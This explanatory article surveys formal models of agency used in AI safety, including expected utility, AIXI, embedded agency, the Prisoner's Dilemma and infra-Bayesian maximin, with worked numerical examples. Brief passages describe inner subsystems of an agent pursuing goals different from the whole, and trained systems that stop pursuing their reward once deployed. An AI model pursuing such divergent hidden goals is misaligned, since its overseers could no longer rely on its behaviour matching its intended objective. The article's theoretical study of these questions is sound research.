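# How agency is modelled in AI safety: formal decision-theoretic and social approaches

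## What a model of an agent contains

In AI safety research, an agent is a system that an observer can describe as choosing actions, based on what it observes, to pursue a goal. Examples include a chess program, a person planning a holiday, an AI system that writes and runs code for hours and, more arguably, a company. Researchers want a precise model of such systems because the danger in an advanced AI system depends heavily on its goals and its beliefs, and either can be wrong without the other. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) gives the example of a delivery drone. The same drone can carry a pizza or a bomb, and even with a friendly goal it will set the pizza down in traffic if its map marks a highway as the delivery address.

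The usual model of an agent comes from decision theory, game theory and reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical rewards. Many newer models began as attempts to fix one of the usual model's well-known faults.

### Action, observation, reward

Time runs in steps. At each step the agent takes an action, and the environment (whatever is on the other side of the exchange) returns an observation and a reward, a number that records how good the result is. Everything that has passed between the two so far is the history. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities of actions, for every possible history, including the many that never come about. An environment has the mirror-image form: for every history and latest action, it gives probabilities for what comes back. Put a policy π and an environment μ together, and every course of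 events has a definite probability, the product of the probabilities of its steps:

$$P(a_1 o_1 \dots a_n o_n) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid h_t)\,\mu(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here $h_t$ is the history before step t, and $o_t$ stands for the observation together with the reward.

The agent does not know which environment it faces. Its prior is the probability it assigns to each candidate environment before observing anything. A utility function assigns a number to each course of events. In reinforcement learning, this number is usually the sum of the rewards. The expected utility of a policy is the average of these numbers, weighted by the probability of each course of events under that policy. The standard agent picks the policy with the highest expected utility.

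For example, a program needs a file on two occasions, and each time it can ask one of two servers. It earns 1 for each file that arrives. The old server delivers with probability 0.6. The new server is either good, and delivers with probability 0.9, or bad, and delivers with probability 0.2. The program's prior assigns probability 0.5 to each possibility. For a single request, the new server therefore delivers with probability 0.55, so the old server is the better choice.

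With two requests, the answer changes because the first result is evidence about the new server. Bayesian updating multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the observed result under that hypothesis, then rescales the products to sum to 1. If the new server delivers, the products are 0.45 for "good" and 0.10 for "bad", so the probability that it is good rises to 0.82. A second request to it would then succeed with probability 0.77, so the program should use it again. If the new server fails, the probability that it is good falls to 0.11 and a second request to it would succeed with probability 0.28, so the program should switch to the old server. This policy gives 1.245 expected successes, compared with 1.2 for asking the old server twice. The program should therefore try the new server first, even though it is less likely to deliver on that request, because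 the result helps the program choose a server for the second.

Regret is the gap between the reward a benchmark policy would earn and the reward the agent obtains. The benchmark here is the best policy for someone who already knows what the new server is like. If the server is bad, that policy earns 1.2 and the program earns 0.72, so the regret is 0.48. If the server is good, they earn 1.8 and 1.77, so the regret is 0.03. No policy has zero regret in both cases, so learning theorists usually ask whether regret per step shrinks as the run gets longer. The example also assumes that the real server is one of the two kinds on the program's list, which researchers call realizability.

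### What a utility function represents

Expected utility can look like an arbitrary yardstick. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the classic defence of it in 1944, and they began from preferences alone. A lottery, in their sense, is a probability distribution over a finite set of outcomes, and the agent compares lotteries. Levine states the four axioms. Completeness means that the agent can compare any two lotteries, and transitivity that its preferences never run in a circle. Continuity rules out abrupt reversals when probabilities change slightly. Independence requires that mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was. For any preferences that satisfy all four there is a function u on outcomes such that

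$$L \succeq M \iff \sum_{\omega} L(\omega)u(\omega) \ge \sum_{\omega} M(\omega)u(\omega)$$

The agent weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M exactly when L has at least as high an expected utility. The utility function u is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. If the worst outcome has utility 0 and the best has utility 1, then an outcome has utility 0.7 when the agent is indifferent between it and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst. These numbers summarise the agent's choices. The agent behaves *as if* it maximised the expected value of u, whether or not u measures any satisfaction inside it. The theorem takes the probabilities as given. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) lists it as one of three classic representation theorems, along with Leonard Savage's, which also derives the agent's probabilities from its preferences.

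Any behaviour can be described as maximising a utility function. If the whole history counts as the outcome, and u is 1 for the history that occurred and 0 for every other, then the behaviour maximises u. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) makes this point about histories, and *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) adds that the description fits even an "agent" that does nothing. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah concluded that a system is not goal-directed just because a utility function fits it. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* lays out the argument: any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed.

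Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, replied that a pressure towards goals remains. Levine describes one way this could work. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each trade around the circle and end up poorer than it began, so competition may eliminate such agents. That seems right, but it assumes that ending up poorer is what counts, which the axioms do not establish. An agent might simply like circular trades. For AI systems, the premise has to come from training, which often does score results. Even then, as Levine notes, a system trained on a reward often does not pursue that reward once it is deployed in new conditions. The case for expecting goal-directed AI therefore rests on facts about how developers build and select systems rather than on the theorem.

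Computing the choices that the axioms require is a separate problem. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that no agent can do this tractably for a large class of utility functions. Alongside the utility maximiser, Levine presents active inference, a model from theoretical neuroscience that is partly a response to such limits. It represents the goal as a probability distribution over the observations the agent would like to receive. In Levine's example, the goal is a normal body temperature, so a chill counts as a surprise, which the creature reduces by dressing warmly. Minimising surprise is equivalent to maximising a particular utility, the logarithm of the goal distribution, but an active-inference agent also values information directly. The program with two servers tested the new one only because a second request was coming, whereas an active-inference agent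 would see some value in testing it on the last request too.

### AIXI, the limiting case

The server example had two candidate environments. AIXI, a model that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, includes every environment that a computer program could generate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the whole agent in one line, which in the notation above becomes:

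$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \max_{a_{k+1}} \sum_{o_{k+1}} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \Big[\sum_{t=k}^{m} r_t\Big] \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_{1:m})\,=\,o_{1:m}} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Each o again includes the reward r of its step. The present step is k, the last step of the agent's life is m, and $a_{1:m}$ and $o_{1:m}$ are the actions and observations from step 1 to step m. The formula is easiest to read from the right, starting with the programs q for a universal computer U. Each program represents one candidate environment and outputs observations and rewards given the agent's actions. The length of the program in bits is ℓ(q), and $2^{-\ell(q)}$ is its prior weight, so a program ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of the weight. This is the universal prior that Ray Solomonoff devised for predicting sequences.

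The rightmost sum adds the weights of all programs whose output matches the history so far and one possible future. Excluding programs that don't match the history is all that Bayesian updating requires here, because a deterministic program gives the past a probability of either 1 or 0. (Noisy environments are represented as mixtures of deterministic ones.) The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end. The alternating sums and maxima in front of it average over what the environment may return and assume that the agent will take the best action at each later step, given what it will have seen by then. The program with the servers did the same on a small scale. The leftmost term, arg max, selects the first action of the best plan.

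Hutter calls AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), AIXI sets the upper bound on the Legg–Hutter score, a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments and gives simpler ones more weight. This is true almost by definition, since AIXI maximises the average that the score measures. No one can run AIXI, however, because it is only limit-computable, which means that a program can produce approximations that eventually settle on the right action but cannot in general tell when they have settled. Hutter reports that one approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, did learn tic-tac-toe, Pacman and a simplified form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

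The choice of prior matters even in "universal" models. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes Leike and Hutter's "dogmatic prior", under which the agent starts nearly certain that any departure from some arbitrary policy will bring zero reward from then on. The agent may therefore never depart from that policy, and so never learn that its belief was wrong.

### An agent inside its world

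*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes the original AIXI as a Cartesian dualist. It interacts with its environment from outside, and nothing that happens there can overwrite its policy. Events in the environment can overwrite a real agent's policy. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the difference with two characters. Alexei plays a video game. He sees the screen, presses buttons, and can hold every possible version of the game in his head. Emmy acts in the real world. She is part of the world she is trying to change and is made of the same material. AIXI is a good theory of agents like Alexei, but Demski and Garrabrant name four difficulties in developing an equally good theory of agents like Emmy.

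- Decision theory: Alexei can compare actions by working out what the game would return for each. Emmy's choice is itself a fact about the world, and she will only ever take one action, so it is unclear what comparing it with the others amounts to.
- Embedded world-models: Emmy is smaller than her world and cannot store a complete, accurate model of it. The truth is then missing from her hypotheses, and many guarantees about Bayesian learning lapse.
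- Robust delegation: an agent that builds a more intelligent successor, or rewrites itself, needs the result to keep to the original goals. The successor has to learn those goals from something less intelligent than itself and easy to manipulate.
- Subsystem alignment: an agent has parts, and a part that does its own planning may work towards a different goal from the whole. Emmy can create such a part by accident when she searches a space of possible solutions rich enough to contain agents.

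The decision-theory difficulty is a practical problem for anyone trying to program an agent. *Embedded Agency* also describes the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose the agent knows its own code well enough to be certain that it will take the five. Taking the ten then has probability zero, so calculating the expected reward *given* that it takes the ten involves dividing by zero. Some agents that reason by formal proof do worse, because they can prove that if they take the ten, they get no money. This conditional is true only because they take the five.

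An obvious way to repair AIXI is to have it predict its own actions under the same universal distribution as its observations. Wyeth and Hutter proved that this version can fail even in an environment that simply returns each action as the reward. For some sequences of actions, the probability that the model assigns to the correct sequence of rewards shrinks to zero. This failure is narrower than discussions of AIXI's blindness to itself usually suggest. The proof lets an adversary choose the actions, and the agent might never produce such a sequence. Wyeth and Hutter also showed that rescaling the distribution so that its probabilities sum to one lets the agent learn any deterministic environment.

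### When the environment contains another agent

AIXI treats other agents as part of its environment. This works when those agents are simpler than the agent modelling them. It fails when two AIXIs interact, because AIXI considers only computable environments, and an environment containing another AIXI is uncomputable. Game theory instead starts with several agents who all reason, and its standard example is a game in which good reasoning leads to a poor result.

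In the Prisoner's Dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* uses the payoffs below. Each player does better by defecting, whether the other cooperates (5 against 3) or defects (1 against 0), yet if both defect they get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
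|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. Mutual defection is the only equilibrium in the prisoner's dilemma. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher ran an experiment with the game in 1950 and seem to have valued it as a counterexample to the idea that equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

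The phrase "whatever the other does" relies on an assumption about which two theories of choice disagree. Causal decision theory weights each outcome by how likely the action is to cause it. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, the dependence of outcomes on acts has to be "causal rather than merely evidential". Evidential decision theory weights each outcome by its probability given that the agent takes the action. Any correlation counts, even one like that between being in hospital and having a broken leg, where the first does not cause the second.

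Suppose an agent plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. If both are sure to choose alike, an evidential reasoner compares a payoff of 3 for mutual cooperation with 1 for mutual defection, and cooperates. A causal reasoner holds that its choice has no effect on the copy. If the copy cooperates with probability p, defecting earns 4p + 1 and cooperating earns 3p, so the causal reasoner defects whatever p is. The two reasoners disagree for the same reason in Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor has already acted on a forecast of the agent's choice.

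### Ideal agents and agents as found

AIXI and the two decision theories are models of how an agent should choose, while other models describe what agents are like. *Normative vs descriptive models of agency* divides AI safety research in this way, and sums up the normative side as "The Hunt for Embedded AIXI". Researchers on the descriptive side hope eventually to take a physical description of a squirrel, or the weights of a neural network, and identify whatever goals and world-model are there.

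Designing agents and describing them call for different theorems. *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* explains that a designer needs to find one agent with very strong properties, even if most agents lack them. Someone describing agents needs results that hold for every system of a certain kind, and will accept weaker properties in exchange. Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, was a major advance for designers, but a biologist can learn almost nothing from it about bacteria or cats.

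Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, give a purely descriptive account of agency, with no standard for how an agent ought to act. They treat agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which a system can have to a greater or lesser degree: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning and self-monitoring, learning, and autonomy. A sponge larva, which can swim towards light and find a place to anchor on the reef but cannot plan, has a low degree of agency. So does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the map of a room. Both still differ in kind from a grain of sand carried by a current, even when its path looks like theirs.

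The label "bottom-up" can mislead because people use it for opposing approaches. It can mean building an agent from mathematical primitives such as priors and utility functions, or starting from existing animals, markets and trained networks and working back to a theory. Hutter, by contrast, calls AIXI "top-down" because he derives the agent from a general definition of intelligence, and he reserves "bottom-up" for gradually improving existing algorithms.

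Formal decision-theoretic and social approaches to agency address two questions. The first is how an agent should form beliefs and make choices when the world is too large for it to model and may react to predictions of what it will do. The second is how agents recognise one another as agents and how they then interact.

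## Why one probability distribution is not enough

The program that chose between two servers had a guarantee that real agents lack, because the actual server had to be one of the two kinds on its list. Much of what theorists can prove about Bayesian learning depends on this condition, called realizability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* (Gelb, 2025) illustrates this with a theorem by Blackwell and Dubins. If the prior assigns the true environment any positive probability, the agent's predictions under its own policy eventually match the truth, though its beliefs about policies it never tries can stay wrong. If the prior assigns the true environment probability zero, the prior is misspecified and the theorem does not apply. Updating cannot correct this, because it multiplies the prior probability, so a probability of zero stays zero.

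An agent smaller than its world cannot hold a full description of it, as Demski and Garrabrant's Emmy illustrated. Gelb bases this on what she calls irreflexivity: an agent cannot specify a hypothesis with greater computational complexity than its own. The world contains the agent and much else, so it is more complex than the agent. Other agents add to the difficulty. If a predictor has a perfect model of Bob, Bob cannot have a perfect model of the predictor, because that model would contain a perfect model of Bob. So realizability fails for any agent in the real world, and the guarantees no longer apply. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed infra-Bayesianism as a theory of learning for agents in this position. Kosoy says that Bayesian agents have "a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

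A commenter on Gelb's post disputed irreflexivity with an example about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. One function returns the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another, and another returns the size of the largest group with no lines between them. Both are infeasible to compute for large graphs, but a learner can find out which one it faces with a single query. It submits n points that are all joined, and the answer is n for the first function and 1 for the second. So a learner can identify a rule that it could not carry out. Someone replying in the same thread granted this but called such cases contrived, and found it extremely implausible that anyone could write down a learnable list of hypotheses that includes an exact description of the universe. That seems right, but it makes the premise a judgement about the world, though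 a very safe one, rather than a theorem about complexity.

A lapsed guarantee is not yet a failure. Suppose an agent watches a series of coin flips and assumes that they are independent, with some fixed bias, and that all biases are equally likely at the start. After h heads in n flips, Bayes' rule then gives Laplace's rule of succession:

$$P(\text{next flip is heads}) = \frac{h+1}{n+2}$$

If heads and tails alternate, the agent's estimate settles at 1/2. The agent misses the pattern, but no other fixed bias would do better. In Gelb's harder case, each run is twice as long as the last: one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on. After 1,023 flips, the last 512 of them tails, the agent has seen 341 heads and is about 95 percent sure that the coin's bias towards heads lies between 0.30 and 0.36. The next 1,024 flips are all heads, after which the agent is equally sure that the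 bias lies between 0.65 and 0.69. The 2,048 flips after that are all tails. More data narrows the agent's range without bringing it any closer to the truth.

Adding "runs that double" to the list of hypotheses would solve the problem for this coin. But an agent in the real world will always have left out some hypothesis, and it can't know in advance whether the omission is harmless.

### Bob, Ingrid and Omega

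Gelb's main thought experiment, "Dutch-booking Bayesians", pits a player against Omega, a very good predictor. There are two yes-no questions, and the answer to each is "yes" with probability 1/2. Omega chooses which one to ask, and the player can bet on "yes", bet on "no" or decline. A correct bet wins $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1.

Bob is a Bayesian. He has one joint probability distribution over the two true answers and Omega's choice of question, and he assumes that his bet does not influence the truth. Whatever that distribution is, he can bet on the likelier answer to whichever question comes up, and so expects to be right at least half the time. Betting then looks worth at least 0.5 × 1.10 − 0.5 × 1 = $0.05 a round. But Omega foresees his bets and asks a question that he will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob would be right on both questions only a quarter of the time, so each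 round really brings him

$$\tfrac14 \times 1.10 - \tfrac34 \times 1 = -0.475$$

A Dutch book is a set of bets that each look acceptable but together guarantee a loss. Here Bob loses only on average, though over many rounds a loss is nearly certain. He could avoid this loss by adding the hypothesis that Omega's choice depends on how he will bet, but Gelb argues that this would require giving up Bob's ordinary assumption about causes.

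Ingrid, an infra-Bayesian, keeps all the distributions that Bob might have held and values each plan by its worst expected payoff across them. For any fixed plan of answers, there is a distribution in which Omega tends to ask the questions she gets wrong, so every such plan has a negative value. Declining is worth 0, so she declines.

The strength of this example depends on what we assume about Omega. If Omega picked questions at random, Ingrid would give up an average of 5 cents a round by declining to bet. She would also have no need to decline if she could answer by tossing a coin that Omega could not predict. She would then be right half the time whatever Omega asked, and betting would be worth 5 cents a round. Bob has no reason to toss the coin, because under any single distribution some definite answer does at least as well.

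### Sets of probabilities and the maximin rule

Ingrid's uncertainty about Omega is Knightian: she assigns no probabilities to the ways Omega might choose. Her belief is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions. "Convex" means that the set contains every weighted average of its members, and "closed" that it contains its own boundary. The lower expectation of a quantity f over a credal set C is its smallest expected value over the members, and the maximin rule selects the policy whose lower expectation of reward is highest:

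$$\underline{E}_C[f] = \min_{P \in C} E_P[f], \qquad \pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\, \min_{P \in C} E_P[\text{reward} \mid \pi]$$

With a single distribution in C, this is ordinary expected-utility maximisation.

Mahtani, in *Imprecise Probabilities*, considers a bet on tomorrow's rain by someone whose probability for rain ranges from 0.4 to 0.8. The bet costs £5 and pays £10 if it rains, so its lower expectation is −5 + 0.4 × 10 = −£1. The opposite bet, which pays £10 if it stays dry, has a lower expectation of −5 + 0.2 × 10 = −£3. Someone following the maximin rule therefore rejects both. No one with a precise probability can do so, because whenever one side has a negative expected value the other has a positive one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) treats the freedom to reject both bets as an advantage, a way of suspending judgement. A single probability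 also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Someone who has seen a hundred tosses split evenly and someone who knows nothing about the coin may both say 1/2, whereas credal sets can represent the informed belief as {0.5} and the uninformed one as [0, 1].

A drawback of representing belief with a convex set is that mixing distributions can lose a property they share. Suppose events X and Y each have probability 1/3 under one distribution and 2/3 under another, and are independent under both. Under an even mixture of the two, "X and Y" has probability 5/18, but independence would require 1/4. The convex set therefore includes distributions under which X and Y are not independent. This doesn't affect how the maximin rule compares fixed options, since an average of two expected values is never lower than both of them.

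### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known evidence that people treat unknown probabilities differently from known ones comes from Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone will draw one ball, and a winning bet pays 1.

| Bet | Chance of winning | Lower expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/3 |
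| Black | 0 to 2/3 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 to 1 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people prefer red to black, and also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. No single probability distribution allows both preferences. The first requires red to be more probable than black. The second requires black-or-yellow to be more probable than red-or-yellow, so black must be more probable than red once yellow is removed from both sides. The maximin rule yields both preferences, as the last column shows.

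Maximin is not the only rule that fits the urn choices. Ellsberg's own rule, as Mahtani explains it, takes a weighted average of an option's estimated value and its lowest expected value, and it gives the same choices for any positive weight on the lowest value. The example also does not show that the choices are rational. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Al-Najjar and Weinstein think that people carry over a habit from ordinary life, where someone who offers a bet usually has an advantage. An agent with precise probabilities who suspected that the urn was rigged could make the same choices. Some experiments also find that the pattern is less common than its fame suggests.

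### A bandit with interval chances

The same reasoning applies to a reinforcement learner. A bandit problem is a repeated choice among options ("arms") with uncertain rewards. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes a bandit with two arms, each of which pays either 1 or 0. Before every pull, an unknown and possibly hostile mechanism resets each arm's chance of paying 1, within [0.3, 0.7] for the first arm and [0.4, 0.8] for the second. The lower expectations are 0.3 and 0.4, so the maximin rule picks the second arm every time and secures an average reward of at least 0.4.

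A Bayesian has to turn the intervals into a prior before choosing. With a prior concentrated on chances of 0.7 for the first arm and 0.4 for the second, the Bayesian chooses the first arm, whose true chance may be only 0.3. A uniform prior over the intervals gives averages of 0.5 and 0.6, so the Bayesian chooses the second arm, as maximin does. The example shows that the Bayesian's choice depends on a prior that the stated facts do not supply, not that Bayesians in general choose badly. Regret, measured against someone who knows the chances, can reach 0.3 a pull for an agent that stays with the second arm and 0.5 for one that stays with the first. The maximin agent stays with the second arm even after the first has paid well for a long time. This would be foolish with ordinary slot machines, but here past results give no information about the next pull.

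As the dogmatic prior showed, the choice of prior may never stop mattering for an agent that chooses its own data, however much data it gathers. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) also shows that AIXI's Legg–Hutter intelligence can be arbitrarily close to the minimum when measured with a different universal prior from AIXI's own.

### What the maximin axioms establish

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed which preferences amount to maximising expected utility. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, did the same for maximin, using six axioms about how an agent compares acts. An act assigns a lottery to each possible state of the world, and a constant act assigns the same lottery to every state. Mixing two acts means mixing their lotteries state by state, as if a coin toss decided which act to carry out.

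- Weak order: preferences over acts are complete and transitive, as in the classical theorem.
- Certainty-independence: mixing two acts with the same constant act, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them as it was.
- Continuity: if f is better than g and g is better than h, then some mixture of f and h is better than g and some other mixture is worse.
- Monotonicity: an act that gives at least as good a lottery in every state is at least as good.
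- Uncertainty aversion: if the agent is indifferent between two acts, any mixture of them is at least as good as either.
- Non-degeneracy: the agent is not indifferent among all acts.

Preferences satisfy the first five axioms exactly when there are a utility function u and a closed convex set C of probability distributions such that

$$f \succeq g \iff \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(f)] \ge \min_{P \in C} E_P[u(g)]$$

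As before, u is unique except for its zero and unit. Adding the sixth axiom makes C unique as well.

The second axiom departs from the classical theory. Standard independence allows mixing with any act, and Gilboa and Schmeidler object that this ignores hedging. In Ellsberg's urn, a bet on black and a bet on yellow each have a lower expectation of 0, so the agent is indifferent between them. If it tosses a fair coin to choose between them, it wins with probability 1/3 whatever the urn contains. It therefore prefers the mixture to either bet, which violates standard independence but is consistent with uncertainty aversion. Ingrid's coin toss worked in the same way. A constant act cannot provide a hedge, because it pays the same in every state.

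The theorem shows that the maximin rule is a coherent pattern of preference, and that anyone who accepts the axioms is committed to it. Gilboa and Schmeidler point out that the theorem also supports the rule the statistician Abraham Wald recommended in 1950 for problems without a known prior. But the theorem assumes uncertainty aversion, and gives people who don't share it no reason to adopt it. The set C describes the agent's choices, and the axioms don't tie it to the evidence, so an agent could satisfy them all with a set that is far too narrow or far too wide.

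### Ignorance inside AIXI

The probabilities that AIXI assigns to the possible next observations can add up to less than 1, even though AIXI looks like the purest case of an agent with one prior. For example, it might assign probability 0.5 to a 0 and 0.3 to a 1, leaving 0.2 unassigned. This happens because some of the programs in its universal mixture produce a few observations and then run forever without producing another, and no algorithm can filter them all out.

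Earlier work interpreted the missing 0.2 as the agent's chance of dying. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that interpreting it as ignorance is just as natural. The 0.2 may then belong to either observation, and the belief becomes a credal set in which the probability of a 0 ranges from 0.5 to 0.7. They value a policy using the Choquet integral, a way of averaging with probabilities that are not additive. For beliefs of this kind, it equals the lower expectation over the set. AIXI's usual value function is a special case. This is easy to see when the lowest possible reward is zero, because the worst continuation then gives the agent zero reward, the same as death.

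With other rewards, the choice of interpretation can change what the agent should do. Wyeth and Hutter describe a "perilous" environment in which action 1 safely gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives 2 but has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction first. The reward at step t is weighted by (1/2)^t. Always taking action 1 has a value of 1. If the missing probability means death, always taking action 2 has a value of 2/3. If it instead represents unknown continuations that give at least 1 per step, always taking action 2 has a value of 4/3 and becomes the better policy. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death, and they find that the ignorance interpretation can be easier to compute. However, this interpretation covers only programs in the mixture that stop producing output, not environments the mixture leaves out.

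### The price of caution

The complaint that maximin is too cautious rests partly on a misunderstanding. The rule ranks each action by its worst expected value over the credal set, which need not involve the worst outcome. A maximin agent will stake 1 to win 1 on a coin that it knows lands its way 60 percent of the time. It is cautious only about uncertainty to which it assigns no probabilities, so whether it is too cautious depends on how much of that uncertainty there is.

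In another experiment by Aryal and colleagues, the two arms succeed with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the agent does not know which is which. In risky worlds, the better arm also has some chance of a reward of −1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent had an ordinary prior over which arm was better but left the probability of being in a risky world unspecified. When 99 percent of worlds were risky, its median regret was 9.6, the same as for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. A Bayesian agent that assigned risky worlds a probability of only 1 percent had a median regret of 609.6. When 99 percent of worlds were safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's median regret was 39.6, against 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with the correct prior. Its caution therefore added 39.2 to median regret when most worlds were safe, much less than the 600 added by the wrong prior when most were risky.

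Simulations by philosophers are less favourable to imprecise probability. In *Ambiguous Decisions in Bayesianism and Imprecise Probability*, Radzvilas, Peden and De Pretis had computer players bet on a coin of unknown bias. In each game, a player saw four new tosses and could then buy a ticket on the next toss or abstain. A ticket cost δ for heads or 1 − δ for tails and paid 1 if it won, with δ drawn at random between 0 and 1 for each game. Each test ran for 1,000 games, with the coin's probability of heads set at 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. "Stan", the precise Bayesian, began with a uniform prior over biases and maximised expected winnings. The imprecise players began with a set of priors and used nine different decision rules. Stan earned more on average than any of them. Some matched Stan at some biases, but none did better at any, and the gap was clearest when the coin was strongly biased.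 Stan was also better at avoiding net losses, which is surprising because avoiding losses is the usual argument for caution. Players that abstained early had no winnings to offset their later losses.

*Ambiguity, Coherence and Performance* (Peden, Radzvilas and colleagues, 2025) works through a game in which a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and eight of the nine tosses so far were heads. A ticket on heads costs δ, here 0.7, which is 0.2 less than it is worth. Stan's probability for heads is 9/11, or 0.82, so Stan buys it. The imprecise player's probabilities for heads still run from 0.08 to 0.98, because the priors that change least with evidence carry the weight of about a hundred imaginary tosses. This player's decision rule gives three-quarters of the weight to the best expected payoff and one-quarter to the worst, which leads it to buy the ticket on tails. That optimistic rule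 had been the best of the imprecise rules in earlier tests. A maximin player with the same set of probabilities would abstain here and at any other price between 0.08 and 0.98.

A set that includes every possible probability is worse still, because evidence never narrows its range. If some of its priors take arbitrarily large amounts of evidence to shift, the probability of another head still ranges from 0 to 1 after 100 heads in a row. This problem is called belief inertia, and the usual solution is to leave out the most extreme priors, but that means claiming to know more than one does. *The Ambiguity Dilemma for Imprecise Bayesians* (2024), the full paper on the first set of simulations, is named after this trade-off, in which sets that represent ignorance better lead to worse decisions.

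These results are strong evidence against using wide credal sets for problems like this one. They are weaker evidence against the argument from missing hypotheses, because the task suits Stan. The coin has a fixed bias and Stan's prior covers every possible bias, so realizability holds. A coin with runs of doubling length would have tested that argument better. The experiment with the dangerous arm favours the opposite side, since its badly informed Bayesian was wrong by a factor of 99. Neither set of simulations addresses the empirical question of how often real priors are as good as Stan's or as bad as that Bayesian's.

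### Two bets in a row

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities Should be Sharp*, objected that imprecise probabilities are a bad guide to sequences of choices. Let H be an uncertain claim, such as that it will rain tomorrow. Bet A loses $10 if H is true and wins $15 if it is false. Bet B wins $15 if H is true and loses $10 if it is false. A person who knows about both bets in advance is offered A and then, immediately afterwards, B. Taking both guarantees a gain of $5, so refusing both can't be rational.

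Now suppose that the person's probability for H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8. Over that range, the lowest expected value is −$5 for Bet A alone and −$7.50 for Bet B alone. Someone who applies maximin to each bet separately refuses both and gives up a sure gain. Elga considered stricter rules, such as using the midpoint of the interval. Under the midpoint rule, a ticket that pays $100 if H is true is worth exactly $45. If the evidence is too weak to justify a precise probability of 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a precise price of $45. Elga concluded that perfectly rational agents have precise probabilities.

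The best reply for maximin is that the agent should look ahead. If it accepts A, it will also accept B, because accepting both guarantees $5, while stopping at A has a lower expectation of −$5. If it refuses A, it will refuse B too and end up with nothing. Knowing this, it accepts A. In *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, Elga (2012) accepted this reply and withdrew his criticism as it applies to maximin. He credits the reply to Sahlin and Weirich and to Teddy Seidenfeld. An agent that applies maximin to whole policies reaches the same answer directly, because "accept both" has the highest lower expectation of the four fixed combinations.

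This reply works only if the agent knows that B is coming. An agent that refuses A and then gets a surprise offer of B will end up with nothing, but when it refused A it did not know that it could get a sure $5. Other philosophers defend other rules. Rinard (2015), in *A Decision Theory for Imprecise Probabilities*, proposes that when the distributions in the set disagree about whether an act is permissible, there is no fact of the matter. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, find Elga's assumptions about rational sequences of choices too strong. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers a rule that solves the puzzle but then constructs a harder one, so the general dispute remains open.

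### Learning that widens a belief

Elga's correction mentions a remaining drawback of maximin, which sometimes requires an agent to pay to avoid relevant information. The cause is dilation, in which learning something makes a belief less precise. In an example from the philosopher Roger White, Ingrid knows nothing about a claim X, so her probability x for it ranges from 0 to 1. A friend who knows whether X is true paints over both faces of a fair coin. He writes whichever is true, "X" or "not X", on the heads side and the other on the tails side. He tosses the coin in front of her, and it lands with "X" showing.

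Before the toss, her probability for heads was exactly 1/2. Now the coin has landed heads only if X is true. The probability that X is true and the coin lands heads is x/2. The probability that "X" shows is x/2 + (1 − x)/2 = 1/2, whatever x is. Dividing one by the other gives

$$P(\text{heads} \mid \text{"X" shows}) = x$$

So her probability for heads now ranges from 0 to 1. If "not X" had come up, it would have had the same range. It seems absurd that looking at a fair coin should make her lose a good belief about it, and that she could know this in advance.

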